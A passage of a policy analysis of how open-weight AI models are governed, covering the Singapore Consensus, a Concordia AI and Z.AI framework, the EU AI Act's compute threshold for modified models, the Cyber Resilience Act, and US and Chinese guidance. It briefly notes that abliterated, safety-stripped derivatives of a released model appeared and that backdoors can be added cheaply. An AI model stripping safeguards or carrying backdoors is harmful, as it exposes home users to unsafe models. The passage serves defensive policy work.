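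The Singapore Consensus recommends similar research. It also recommends public awareness and resilience because it treats the spread of open-weight models as inevitable. Its companion report gives more immediate advice, such as asking model developers to supply verifiable evidence of a model's origin for agents' identity records and to signal important changes such as fine-tuning.

The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. It puts more emphasis on platforms and recommends that people who adapt, host or deploy models have their own internal safety processes. But it covers only models close to the most capable available, partly to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem. This excludes most models that fit on a laptop.

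The framework presents Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Even so, abliterated versions soon appeared on Hugging Face. Careful testing before release is still worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether derivatives are safe.

All three documents recommend provenance tools while accepting that people can defeat them. Signed quantized versions published by developers would probably help home users more than better watermarks, but neither Casper and colleagues nor Tse and colleagues propose them. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

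### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from both duties. To qualify, they must license the model so that people can use, modify and share it, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", as models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations are presumed to do. It also doesn't apply to models licensed only for research or non-commercial use, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*.

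Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that open-source models are transparent by nature. That is reasonable for source code, but much less so for weights, which nobody can read the way they read code.

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, set the usual threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is:

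operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is one-third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. If nobody knows how much computation the original training took, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a fallback threshold of one-third of 10²³ operations for models without systemic risk. The fine-tuning would still be about 70,000 times too small to reach that threshold.

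The threshold therefore excludes almost every change that could harm a home user. Adding a backdoor can take a few minutes of computation, and editing a chat template takes no training. The Commission deliberately set a high threshold. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". Those who cross the threshold have to document only their changes and any new training data, which is information that users of most derivatives lack.

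The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance the Commission published in July.

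The Act clearly covers commercial runtimes, but whether it covers weights is less clear. It defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code, which weights don't have. Orrick's summary doesn't discuss this question, but notes that the Commission may issue further guidance on how this law interacts with the AI Act.

If weights count as software, the law would still not cover most volunteers. An individual who offers free software isn't placing it on the market, and a donation link doesn't normally change that. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) says that maintainers are not manufacturers or "stewards" by default. Stewards are organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. They need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with regulators, but the European Commission confirms that they don't face administrative fines. Manufacturers can be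 fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

It is uncertain how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to hubs. Under a draft recital quoted in ds9a.nl's *EU CRA*, hosting products on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting them on the market. But BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* lists hosting as one kind of support that can make an organisation a steward.

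The rule most likely to help home users requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the open-source components they build into their products, though it doesn't make them responsible for each component's own compliance. If regulators apply this rule to bundled models, a company selling a local AI assistant would have to consider where its model file came from, but the volunteer who converted the file would have no new duties.

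### Guidance in the US and China

The US guidance described in the Singapore Consensus mainly covers agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation suggest different levels of trust for agents' tools depending on how people use them. The two bodies also launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. This work could make the defaults in agent programs safer, but it doesn't require anyone to record how they changed a model, and least privilege is not yet an enforceable rule.

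Chinese guidance addresses downloads more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, a framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls on model providers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model.
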